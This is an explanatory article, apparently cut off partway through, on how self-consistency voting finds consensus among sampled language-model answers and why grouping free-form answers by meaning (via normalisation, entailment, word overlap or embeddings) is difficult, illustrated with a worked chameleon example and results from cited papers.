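# Why agreement among free-form answers is harder to detect than among short answers, and how grouping them can fail

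## What is a consensus among sampled answers, and why is it easy to find when answers are short?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question should produce the same answer every time. If it instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, repeated runs produce different texts, which may end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Zero means greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The answers a model gives to the same question over several runs with random drawing are its sampled answers.

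The consensus among sampled answers is the most common answer. People use it as the model's best answer, or as a sign of how far to trust the model on that question. When the answers are numbers, single words or multiple-choice letters, you can find the consensus by counting. Sentences and paragraphs are harder to count because you must first decide which ones mean the same thing, and the count depends on that decision.

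### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 outputs per question, and kept the final answer that occurred most often. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to arrive at the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. The reasoning itself plays no part in the vote. In the notation of the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), with N sampled outputs y₁ to y_N and a set A of possible final answers, the rule is

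$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\mathrm{Extract}(y_k) = a)$$

Extract takes the final answer from an output. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. The rule returns the answer with the most votes.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to the output, but this gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting.

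Gains this large were measured on models from 2022. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five responses per question from eight newer reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found no meaningful effect on performance. The six larger models already answered at least 92% of the questions correctly with a single response, so voting could correct few errors.

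### The largest group and the majority

The winning answer needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer, although papers usually call the method majority voting. If nine sampled answers consist of four 12s, three 15s and two 18s, then 12 wins even though five of the nine answers differ from it.

Such wins are common in small models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took five samples per problem from two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, on GSM8K and on the harder competition problems of MATH-500. On average, the five samples from Qwen-2.5-0.5B contained 3.8 distinct answers, and the winning answer held 42% of the votes. For Gemma-3-1B, the averages were 3.0 distinct answers and 58% of the votes. The winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 72% of the problems for Qwen and 47% for Gemma.

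Answers can also tie for first place, so a rule is needed to choose between them. In the data from *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), with 50 samples per question, two or more answers tied for first in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The paper broke these ties by choosing the numerically lowest answer. Yang and colleagues instead chose the tied answer to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

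Some procedures require at least half of the samples to agree. The self-consistency baseline in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) first produces one answer at temperature zero, then samples several more at temperature one. It returns the first answer only if at least half of the extra samples support it, and otherwise abstains. On the nine answers above, such a rule would return nothing, whereas standard self-consistency returns 12.

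### What agreement is used for

Agreement can be used to decide when to abstain as well as to choose an answer. The share of sampled answers that match the most common one can be used to estimate confidence, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats it as one of the basic measures. The estimate is rough. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness in all twelve settings tested.

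A third use is to flag invented facts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The paper calls claims that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way confabulations. SelfCheckGPT, a detection method tested in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), is based on the same idea, that facts tend to recur across samples while inventions diverge.

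In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) sorted the sampled answers into groups and took the final answer from the largest. As the warning signal, they used semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Because the answer and the warning depend on the same groups, an error in the grouping would affect both.

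### Counting needs a partition

Before the answers can be counted, they must form a partition, which means they are divided into groups so that each answer belongs to exactly one. Otherwise, an answer could be counted twice or not at all.

A relation such as "says the same as" produces a partition if it is reflexive (every answer says the same as itself), symmetric (if answer A says the same as B, then B says the same as A) and transitive (if A says the same as B, and B the same as C, then A says the same as C). A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and its groups are equivalence classes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) applies this idea to language by using each class to represent one meaning that a model's text can have.

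Transitivity is the easiest of the three properties to violate. For example, if two numbers match when they differ by no more than 0.5, then 10.4 matches both 10.0 and 10.8, but 10.0 and 10.8 do not match each other. The rule does not determine whether the program should group all three answers together or pair 10.4 with only one of the others, and if so, which one. The largest group could therefore contain either three answers or two.

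Exact matching of extracted answers never runs into this problem. Extraction is a function that turns each output into one string, and two outputs count as the same when their strings are identical. Any relation of the form "has the same value under this function" is an equivalence relation. The program also doesn't have to compare outputs with one another. It reads each output once and adds one to the tally for its string, so 40 outputs take 40 steps.

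The extraction can be crude. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", and for commonsense questions they took the whole string after those words. This worked because the examples in their prompts used that format and the models mostly copied it. A parser may pick the wrong number and assign the vote to the wrong group, but the groups still form a partition, so the largest one is well defined.

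### Cracks between short answers, and how normalisation repairs them

The same answer can be written as different strings. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) give the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are the same number, in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models*. Suppose that, of nine sampled answers, three are 1/√3, two are √3/3 and four are 1/2. Counting identical strings picks 1/2 with four votes, even though five answers agree on the other number. Putting answers that mean the same thing into different groups is a split error.

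Counting different wordings as separate answers can also distort the confidence without changing the winner. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Paris comes first either way, but the leading answer has a share of only 0.5 when the two forms are counted separately, which looks like real doubt, and 0.9 when they are combined.

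The usual fix is normalisation, which rewrites every extracted answer in a standard form before the count. It may remove capitals, spaces and units, drop an opening "It's", or rewrite a fraction so that its denominator contains no root. Normalisation is also a function, so the result is still a partition. Its only effect on the groups is to merge some of them.

For mathematics, a symbolic checker can instead test whether two expressions are equal. It recognises equivalences that no simple list of rewriting rules would cover, but it compares only two answers at a time, so 40 answers can need up to 780 comparisons. Chen and colleagues warn that the checking can take as long as generating the answers did.

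Outside mathematics, the standard form is partly a matter of judgement, even for answers of one or two words. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a language model to group short answers by written rules. "1992" and "nineteen ninety-two" belong together, as do "22 episodes" and "22". All refusals form one group, and every answer must go into exactly one group. The rules also put "George Washington" and "Washington" together, which is sensible for a question about the first president. But if the answer could also be the state or the city, the same rule would group answers that mean different things, which is a merge error.

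These choices can greatly affect measured accuracy. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, processed the same stored outputs of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in two ways. When they parsed the outputs with a mathematical checker, voting accuracy on MATH-500 was 54.92%. When they kept only the last expression that the model had put in a box, 36.50% of the outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%. They also compared treating unusable outputs as abstentions with treating them as votes for one shared wrong answer. On tests where such outputs were rare, this choice changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points. On an older collection, in which 22.64% of outputs were unusable, it changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points, because the unusable outputs became a large block of identical wrong votes.

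Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, and added that open text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) treats even HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, as a case where standard voting is unreliable, because the free-form outputs are difficult to map onto distinct answers.

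### Why the grouping of wrong answers matters

Wrong answers need careful grouping as well as correct ones. To win a vote, the correct answer has to beat the most common wrong answer, which gets more votes when the wrong answers agree with one another. Gui and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small example. A stored pool holds 20 answers to one question, of which eight give the same correct answer and twelve are wrong. A program draws nine of the 20 at random, without replacement, and holds a vote, breaking ties at random. The correct answer's chance of winning depends on how the twelve wrong answers are divided.

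There are 167,960 ways to draw nine answers from 20. If all twelve wrong answers are the same, the vote has only two candidates, and the correct one needs at least five of the nine votes. It gets them in 34,420 of the draws, or 20.5%.

If the twelve wrong answers are all different, none can get more than one vote, so two correct answers among the nine drawn are enough to win. 163,780 draws contain at least two correct answers. Another 3,960 contain exactly one, which ties with eight different wrong answers and wins the random tie-break one time in nine, adding the equivalent of 440 wins. The correct answer therefore wins in 164,220 of the 167,960 possible draws, or 97.8%.

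| Correct answers among the nine drawn | Share of draws | If all wrong answers agree | If all wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | loses | loses |
| 1 | 2.4% | loses | wins one time in nine |
| 2 to 4 | 77.0% | loses | wins |
| 5 to 8 | 20.5% | wins | wins |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the third row. An average draw contains 3.6 correct answers, which is too few to make the correct answer the most common one if the wrong answers are all the same, but easily enough if they are spread over many different answers.

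Gui and colleagues prove that these two cases are the extremes. Merging two groups of wrong answers can never help the correct answer, so every other arrangement of the twelve falls between 20.5% and 97.8%. The format of the question narrows this range. With four options there are at most three different wrong answers, and if the twelve split evenly among them, the same arithmetic gives about 70%. With two options all wrong answers must coincide, and the largest group among the nine votes is always a majority.

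The effect also appears in real data, though it is smaller. Gui and colleagues compared how often the largest group of answers was correct with how often the correct answer held more than half the votes. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the first rate was higher by a median of 5.78 points. The gap comes from questions where the correct answer won, or at least tied, without a majority because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

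How divided the wrong answers are depends on the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model weights with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, the outputs contained 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without, and the paper concludes that reasoning concentrates errors on fewer answers. When answers are short, a log of normalised strings is enough to show whether errors are concentrated or scattered. When answers are long, this has to be determined by the grouping rule. If the rule merges different wrong answers, their group can outnumber the correct one, even if every correct answer is in the right group.

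## What is lost when there is no short answer to compare?

If someone asks a model "Why do chameleons change colour?", the whole reply is the answer, so there is no short final answer to extract. Two replies can agree in some respects and differ in others.

The question comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) lists the question's reference answers. Regulating temperature and protecting territory from other chameleons count as correct, while blending into any background counts as incorrect. Real models tend to give a mixture. In an example from *REAL* (2025), a paper on steering language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct names communication, camouflage and temperature regulation. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) quotes a Llama-2 model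 that gives the same three reasons in a different order. The model adds a fourth reason, attracting mates, when it uses the paper's method.

For a worked example, suppose that one model produces these nine sampled answers (the numbers are invented):

| Reasons named | Answers |
|---|---|
| Camouflage only | 3 |
| Communication only | 2 |
| Communication and temperature | 2 |
| Temperature only | 1 |
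| All three | 1 |

### Different wording

"To blend in with their surroundings" and "for camouflage" give the same reason, and sampling produces many such pairs. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the intent of a response (its content) from its phrasing, and notes that a higher temperature varies both, but mostly the phrasing. Sampled answers therefore tend to look more different than they are. Normalisation can't remove all of this variation, because no list of rewriting rules covers every way to phrase an answer.

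A small change in wording can change whether an answer is true. The claim that chameleons blend into "their surroundings" is vague enough to be partly true, but TruthfulQA marks the misconception that they blend into "any background" as false. A comparison rule loose enough to accept paraphrases may miss this difference.

The number of groups grows with answer length, even when answers are only a few words long. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) grouped Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. The longer answers may have differed more in meaning, or the comparison rule may have failed to recognise more of the paraphrases. Either way, there is less agreement to count. If ten answers form ten groups, there is no largest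 group, and semantic entropy calculated from the group sizes is the same whatever the answers are.

### Several claims in one answer

If two answers match only when they name exactly the same reasons, the nine answers form five groups, and "camouflage only" wins with three votes. But five of the nine answers mention communication, the most common reason, and the winning answer leaves it out.

A looser rule could match any two answers that share a reason. The answer with all three reasons would then match each of the other eight, but "camouflage only" and "communication only" would not match each other. Matching under this rule isn't transitive, so the rule doesn't by itself divide the answers into non-overlapping groups.

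Complete matches also become rarer as answers get longer. As an illustration, suppose that two answers match on each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the other details. The probability that they match on all of *d* details is

$$P(\text{match on all } d) = 0.9^d$$

The probability of a complete match is then 0.90 with one detail, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten. Ten sampled answers make 45 pairs, so on average about 40 pairs would match completely with one detail, 27 with five and 16 with ten. To keep the probability at 0.90 with ten details, the answers would have to match on each detail with a probability of about 0.99. These figures assume that details match independently, but details in real answers often occur together, which would make complete matches more common.

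Human and automatic judges can record partial agreement by giving a score. *GENIE* (2026), which measures the novelty of texts, uses a scale on which 4 means two answers are interchangeable and 3 means they share the same general idea but differ notably in scope, emphasis or added detail. Many pairs of chameleon answers would fall below 4 without being completely different. A vote can't use such a score directly, because the answers must be sorted into groups before they can be counted.

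### Level of detail

Answers can also agree at one level of detail and disagree at another. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. The sampled answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. These count as three different answers with one vote each if full dates are compared, but they all give the correct year.

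The chameleon answers have the same problem. Suppose one of the two "communication only" answers is about attracting mates and the other is about warning off rivals. They belong in the same group only if the purpose of the communication doesn't matter.

Many comparison rules use entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961" entails "Barack Obama was born in 1961", but not vice versa. A rule that requires entailment in both directions therefore puts these answers in different groups, even though both are correct.

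Yona and colleagues let the sampled answers determine the level of detail. They sampled several answers and asked a model to state what the answers had in common or, if they shared nothing meaningful, to reply that it did not know. On about 12,000 questions with reference answers at several levels of detail, this raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average compared with standard decoding. Some gain is expected because a year is easier to get right than a date, so they scored informativeness separately, giving less credit to coarser answers.

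### Omission, denial and hedging

An answer that mentions only temperature is compatible with one that names camouflage, because both could be reasons. The answer "For temperature, not for camouflage" contradicts the one that names camouflage. A rule that groups answers only if they list identical reasons separates both temperature answers from the camouflage answer, whether or not they conflict with it.

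Some comparison rules can distinguish an omission from a contradiction. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether one answer entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. An omission would normally be neutral. But when answers are partitioned into groups, the two answers in a neutral pair must go either in the same group or in different ones. When the same paper compares its groups with those of a human annotator, it labels every pair as either entailment or contradiction, which leaves no separate label for an omission.

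Four of the nine answers name camouflage, five don't mention it and none denies it. Camouflage loses by five to four if silence counts as "no", but wins by four to zero if silence counts as an abstention. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, handles a similar problem with separate labels for negative and insufficient evidence, so a candidate who gives no evidence of a skill is not automatically treated as lacking it.

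Whether omitting a reason counts as denying it depends partly on how complete the answer is meant to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry gives the example "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" The reply "Paul is coming" may leave open whether Nina is coming too, whereas "Only Paul and Nina are coming" specifies exactly who is coming. Dekker, in *Mention Some of All*, calls these the "mention some" and "exhaustive" interpretations. If the chameleon answers are exhaustive, every combination of reasons is a different answer. Three possible reasons allow eight combinations, counting the one with no reasons, and ten allow 1,024.

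Free-form answers can also differ in how much they hedge. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) quotes a reply from Qwen3 4B that introduces five "possible explanations" for why chameleons change colour, including that it "could help" with body temperature and "may be related" to mood. The unhedged claim that chameleons change colour to regulate their temperature entails the claim that they may do so, but the reverse does not hold. Grouping the two claims makes sense for finding the most common explanation, but it discards evidence of doubt that matters for measuring confidence.

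People also disagree about whether one text entails or contradicts another. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, with more than one label allowed. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.69 after they reviewed their own and each other's labels. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so agreement on ordinary pairs should be higher.

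### What the asker wants to know

The same nine answers can be grouped correctly in several ways, because people who ask "Why do chameleons change colour?" may want to know different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that a why-question is fully specified only when we know the contrast and the kind of reason wanted. For example, someone may want to know why chameleons change colour when other lizards do not, or why a particular chameleon turned dark this morning and not last night. The reason wanted may be a cause, a purpose or a function.

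The reply from Qwen3 4B mixes different kinds of explanation. Four of its five explanations are mainly about what the colour change does for the animal or what it expresses. The fifth gives a cause, that hormones may trigger the change. Answers about hormones and about signalling to rivals can both be right, since the hormones may produce the signal. But for a biologist studying the mechanism, they are different answers, and only the one about hormones is relevant.

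Even if everyone takes the question to be about function, the grouping still depends on what the answer is for. The last column of the following table gives the entropy of each grouping, calculated as

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the answers in group *j*. Higher values mean less agreement.

| What the asker wants to know | Group sizes | Largest group | Entropy (bits) |
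|---|---|---|---|
| Which reasons there are, as a complete list | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Camouflage only | 2.20 |
| Whether an answer names camouflage | 5, 4 | Does not name it | 0.99 |
| Whether an answer names communication | 5, 4 | Names it | 0.99 |
| Whether any answers contradict each other | 9 | All answers | 0 |

The same answers can look like strong disagreement or complete agreement, depending on how they are grouped. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups free-form medical answers, acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. Its prompt tells the model to separate answers that give different diagnoses, drugs or mechanisms, or incompatible plans. The paper argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is easier to accept when the purpose of the grouping is fixed, as it is in this prompt, than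 when it is left open. The paper also reports a manual check of whether the answers within each of 50 groups were similar. Such a check can find answers that were wrongly grouped together, but finding answers that were wrongly separated requires comparing answers across groups.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. A classifier trained on the researchers' judgements matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs.

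This kind of definition can depend on the order of the answers. In the prompt from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the judge must decide whether reading the second response would add significant ideas, examples or details to the first. The answer with all three reasons adds something for a reader who has seen only "camouflage", but "camouflage" adds nothing for a reader who has seen all three. If the judge follows the prompt literally, the two answers are different in one order and the same in the other. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for groups. For any pair in a group, seeing one response after the other must add little of value for the task. Under that definition, "camouflage" and the three-reason answer belong in separate groups if the asker wants a full explanation.

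### Several right answers

Some questions have several correct answers with different meanings. For example, TruthfulQA lists both "to regulate their temperature" and "to protect their territory" as correct answers to the same question. A model that gives each answer half the time is always correct by that list, but correctly grouping its answers by meaning would produce two equal groups, which would look like uncertainty.

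Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, make this argument with the question "What is a date?", which could be about the calendar, a fruit or a romantic meeting. They describe two hypothetical models whose answers all differ in meaning, so both have the highest possible semantic entropy, even though only the second gives any inadequate answers. A third model mostly repeats a nonsensical answer and has low entropy, so it appears reliable.

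Their alternative is to judge each sampled answer separately and use the share that is adequate as the measure of confidence. For *N* sampled answers, this is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of adequate answers}}{N}$$

Ilia and Aziz tested which measure best predicted whether a model's answer was correct, using OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and ten samples per prompt. On 50 ambiguous reading-comprehension questions, they also grouped the answers by hand to see how well semantic entropy would do without grouping errors. The share of answers that a language model judged adequate still predicted correctness better, so better grouping alone would not have closed the gap on these questions.

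The adequacy measure also did better overall on unambiguous questions, which Ilia and Aziz attribute to its ability to detect confident errors. Agreement alone does not reveal such errors, so only part of the improvement can come from allowing several right answers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the measure outperformed the alternatives for every model except the one with 13 billion parameters. That model's sampled answers differed mostly in wording, leaving less real variety to handle. All of the answers were short, and Ilia and Aziz caution that an adequacy judge would need to be tested again on longer ones.

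### How much accuracy is lost

Mathematics problems let us measure part of the loss, because each response contains both a long explanation and a short answer. A program can group the same responses with and without the explanation and compare the results. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) did this on MATH-500 in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*.

Their method, embedding-based agreement, first uses an embedding model to turn each sampled response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together, but closeness doesn't guarantee the same meaning. A clustering algorithm then starts with each response in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The method chooses how many groups to keep using an automatic score of how compact and well separated they are. Finally, it averages the embeddings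 in the largest group and returns the response closest to that average.

Ontalvilla and colleagues generated 512 responses per problem at temperature 0.7. They drew smaller sets from this pool and averaged the results over 50 draws. The table gives accuracy with 256 samples for the Llama models and 128 for the Qwen models.

| Model | One random response | Whole responses clustered | Extracted answers clustered | Ordinary voting |
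|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.8% | 63.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 8B | 84.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 86.6% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

Clustering whole responses was much better than picking one at random, but worse than voting. It achieved 58% of voting's improvement over a random response for Llama 8B and 78% for Qwen 8B, where it trailed voting by only 1.5 points.

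Most of the loss came from including the explanation. Embedding only the extracted answers closed about two thirds of the gap between embedding whole responses and voting for both 8B models, and around 90% for the two larger ones. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that embeddings still reflect wording and reasoning structure even when the final answers are the same. With only four samples, clustering the extracted answers beat voting, by 60.1% to 58.2% for Llama 8B and 87.7% to 86.4% for Qwen 8B, but by 16 samples voting was ahead for both. Ties are common among four answers, and clustering may have resolved them better.

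These figures combine two sources of error. The clustering may separate responses that have the same final answer, and the response nearest the centre of a mixed group may have a different final answer from most of the group. The figures also come from a task where a program can discard the explanation and keep the answer. In a reply about chameleons, the explanation is the answer, so a program can't recover the lost accuracy by removing it.

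Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested clustering on summaries of news articles, which have no short answer to extract. They scored each summary from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a reference summary. With 256 samples, clustering raised the score from 29.2 to 30.0 for Llama 8B and from 27.8 to 28.2 for Qwen 8B, but did not improve it for Qwen 32B. Without a voting result for comparison, we can't tell how much of the available agreement the method missed. Scoring by word overlap may also underrate a good summary that uses different words from the reference.

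### Separate groups or gradients?

Clustering assumes that the answers form separate groups. Ontalvilla and colleagues tested a simpler method that doesn't use groups. It averages the embeddings of all the sampled responses and returns the response nearest to that average.

The two methods can choose different answers. Suppose we represent each of the nine chameleon answers by three numbers, for camouflage, communication and temperature in that order, with 1 if the answer names that reason and 0 if it doesn't. The overall centre is then (4/9, 5/9, 4/9). The nearest answer is "communication only", at (0, 1, 0), but the largest group is "camouflage only". Real embeddings have far more dimensions and don't represent the reasons so neatly, but the same thing can happen.

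On MATH-500 with 256 samples, the results for the two 8B models were as follows:

| Model | One random response | Nearest the overall centre | Clustering | Farthest from the overall centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.8% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 8B | 84.5% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 74.7% |

The simpler method, choosing the response nearest the overall centre, did as well as clustering for Llama but not for Qwen. With Qwen, it was less than one point better than choosing at random, whereas clustering gained more than five. The gap between the two methods also widened with more samples, from 1.2 points with four to 4.5 with 256. Ontalvilla and colleagues' own figures for Qwen therefore do not support their description of the methods as nearly equivalent for both models.

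They suggest that free-form responses may become gradually denser towards a few main directions of meaning, rather than form sharply separated groups. The Llama result fits this idea, but the Qwen result counts against it as a general description, since clustering found useful structure that the overall centre missed. The low accuracy of the farthest responses shows only that unusual responses are more often wrong, which we would expect with either groups or gradients.

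MATH-500 is also a poor test of the idea because its final answers form separate groups, which voting used to reach 71.9% for Llama 8B. If the embeddings of whole responses look like a gradient, the embeddings or the clustering algorithm may be blurring these groups, as Ontalvilla and colleagues note. The result therefore can't establish that the meanings themselves lie on a gradient.

For answers like those about chameleons, a gradient is more plausible. Answers can range from "camouflage" to "camouflage and communication" to all three reasons, with each step adding one claim. To test this, researchers would need to run the same comparison on explanations or summaries, with human judgements of which answers mean the same thing. If people also placed the answers along a continuum, any boundary between groups would be partly a choice, even with a perfect comparison rule.

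## How does a program decide that two long answers say the same thing?

To find agreement among long answers, a program needs a comparison rule. The rule takes two answers, and often the question as well, and returns either a similarity score or a yes-or-no decision. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe most methods for measuring disagreement as a comparison rule followed by a summarising rule. The comparison rule *s* scores every pair of answers to a question *x*, which gives a table of scores *S*:

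$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x)$$

The summarising rule *F* then turns the table into a single uncertainty score, *U* = *F*(*S*). In semantic entropy, *F* sorts the answers into groups and measures how widely the answers are spread across those groups. Other rules compute *U* from the scores in the table without forming groups.

Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have focused mostly on the summarising rule, *F*, while borrowing the comparison rule, *s*, from tools built for other purposes. If *s* gives a high score to two answers that contradict each other, *F* cannot detect the error.

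The table below lists the main comparison rules and the computation each requires for 20 sampled answers, the number that Hoche and colleagues used. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, or 380 comparisons if the program checks each pair in both directions.

| Comparison rule | Input | Output | Cost for 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Two answers | A score | No model runs |
| Entailment classifier | Two answers, usually with the question | Entailment, neutral or contradiction, in each direction | Up to 380 runs of a small model |
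| Cosine similarity | The embeddings of two answers | A score from −1 to 1 | 20 runs of a small model |
| Language model as judge | A prompt with the question and two or more answers | A label or a grouping | Up to 380 calls, or one call for the whole list |
| Encoder trained for the task | The embeddings of two answers, each computed together with the question | A score from −1 to 1 | 20 runs of a small model |

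### Word overlap

The cheapest rule counts the words that two answers share. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, call their version the unigram consistency score. For each answer *i*, they record a 1 for every token in the vocabulary *V* that appears in the answer and a 0 for every token that doesn't. Writing these values as *v*ᵢ(*t*), the score is

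$$\mathrm{UCS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} v_i(t)\, v_j(t)$$

The sum is the number of different tokens that appear in both answers.

Three answers from Hoche and colleagues show the problem: "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Madrid" and "It's Paris". The first two contradict each other but share five words, while the first and third agree but share only one. Any cut-off for word overlap low enough to group the two Paris answers would also include the Madrid answer, which is a merge error. A higher cut-off would separate the Paris answers, which is a split error. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example of two answers that agree without sharing any words: "The early Polish state" and "Poland".

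Jain and colleagues also propose a weighted score for when the model's token probabilities are available. It replaces each 1 with the average probability that the model assigned to that token in that answer, so a match on an unlikely token counts for less. This could make the Paris problem worse. Suppose the model assigns nearly 1 to each word of "The capital of France is", but only 0.6 to "Paris" in both answers that contain it. Before dividing by vocabulary size, the contradictory pair still scores about 5, while the matching pair falls from 1 to 0.36.

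Neither score adjusts for length. Jain and colleagues left out this adjustment deliberately, to favour varied text over the repetitive text that language models sometimes produce. As a result, a long answer with many different words can score highly against almost anything. They used the scores to choose the answer with the highest average overlap with the others, not to form groups. This improved results most for computer code, and less for summaries and translations.

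### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier is a model trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a classifier trained on pairs of sentences written by people. They counted two answers as equivalent only if the classifier predicted that each entailed the other.

They also put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and doesn't entail anything. After "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

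This works well for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions from TriviaQA and 95.5% on questions about short passages from CoQA. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a similar figure, 94%, for groups of short answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Claude 4.5 checked those groups, and the researchers then reviewed its judgements.

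With longer answers, the typical mistake is a split error, because one answer usually contains something that the other doesn't. Even a small difference in detail can cause one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reports that a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Splitting these answers into two groups made the model appear uncertain. The entailment judgements were correct, but two-way entailment was too strict a definition of "the same answer".

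In other cases the classifier is wrong. Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, compared six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. The answers named three planets, but sorting them by entailment produced five groups, with "The answer is Saturn" separated from "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". Abdaljalil and colleagues explain that the first answer doesn't entail the second because it contains no negation. But the question has only one answer, so if it is Saturn, it can't be Earth, and the two answers do entail each other.

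*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticises two-way entailment as all or nothing, since a small change in wording or an extra correct detail can make two answers count as entirely different. For the chameleon question, an answer with two reasons and one with three can never be equivalent under this rule, however good the classifier is.

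### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Cosine similarity gives partial credit. It measures the angle between the embeddings **a** and **b** of two answers:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

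We can write each chameleon answer as three numbers, one each for camouflage, communication and temperature. "Camouflage only" is (1, 0, 0) and "all three" is (1, 1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1/√3, or about 0.58. "Communication and temperature" is (0, 1, 1), and its similarity is about 0.82 to "all three" and 0 to "camouflage only". Two-way entailment would simply treat all three pairs as different.

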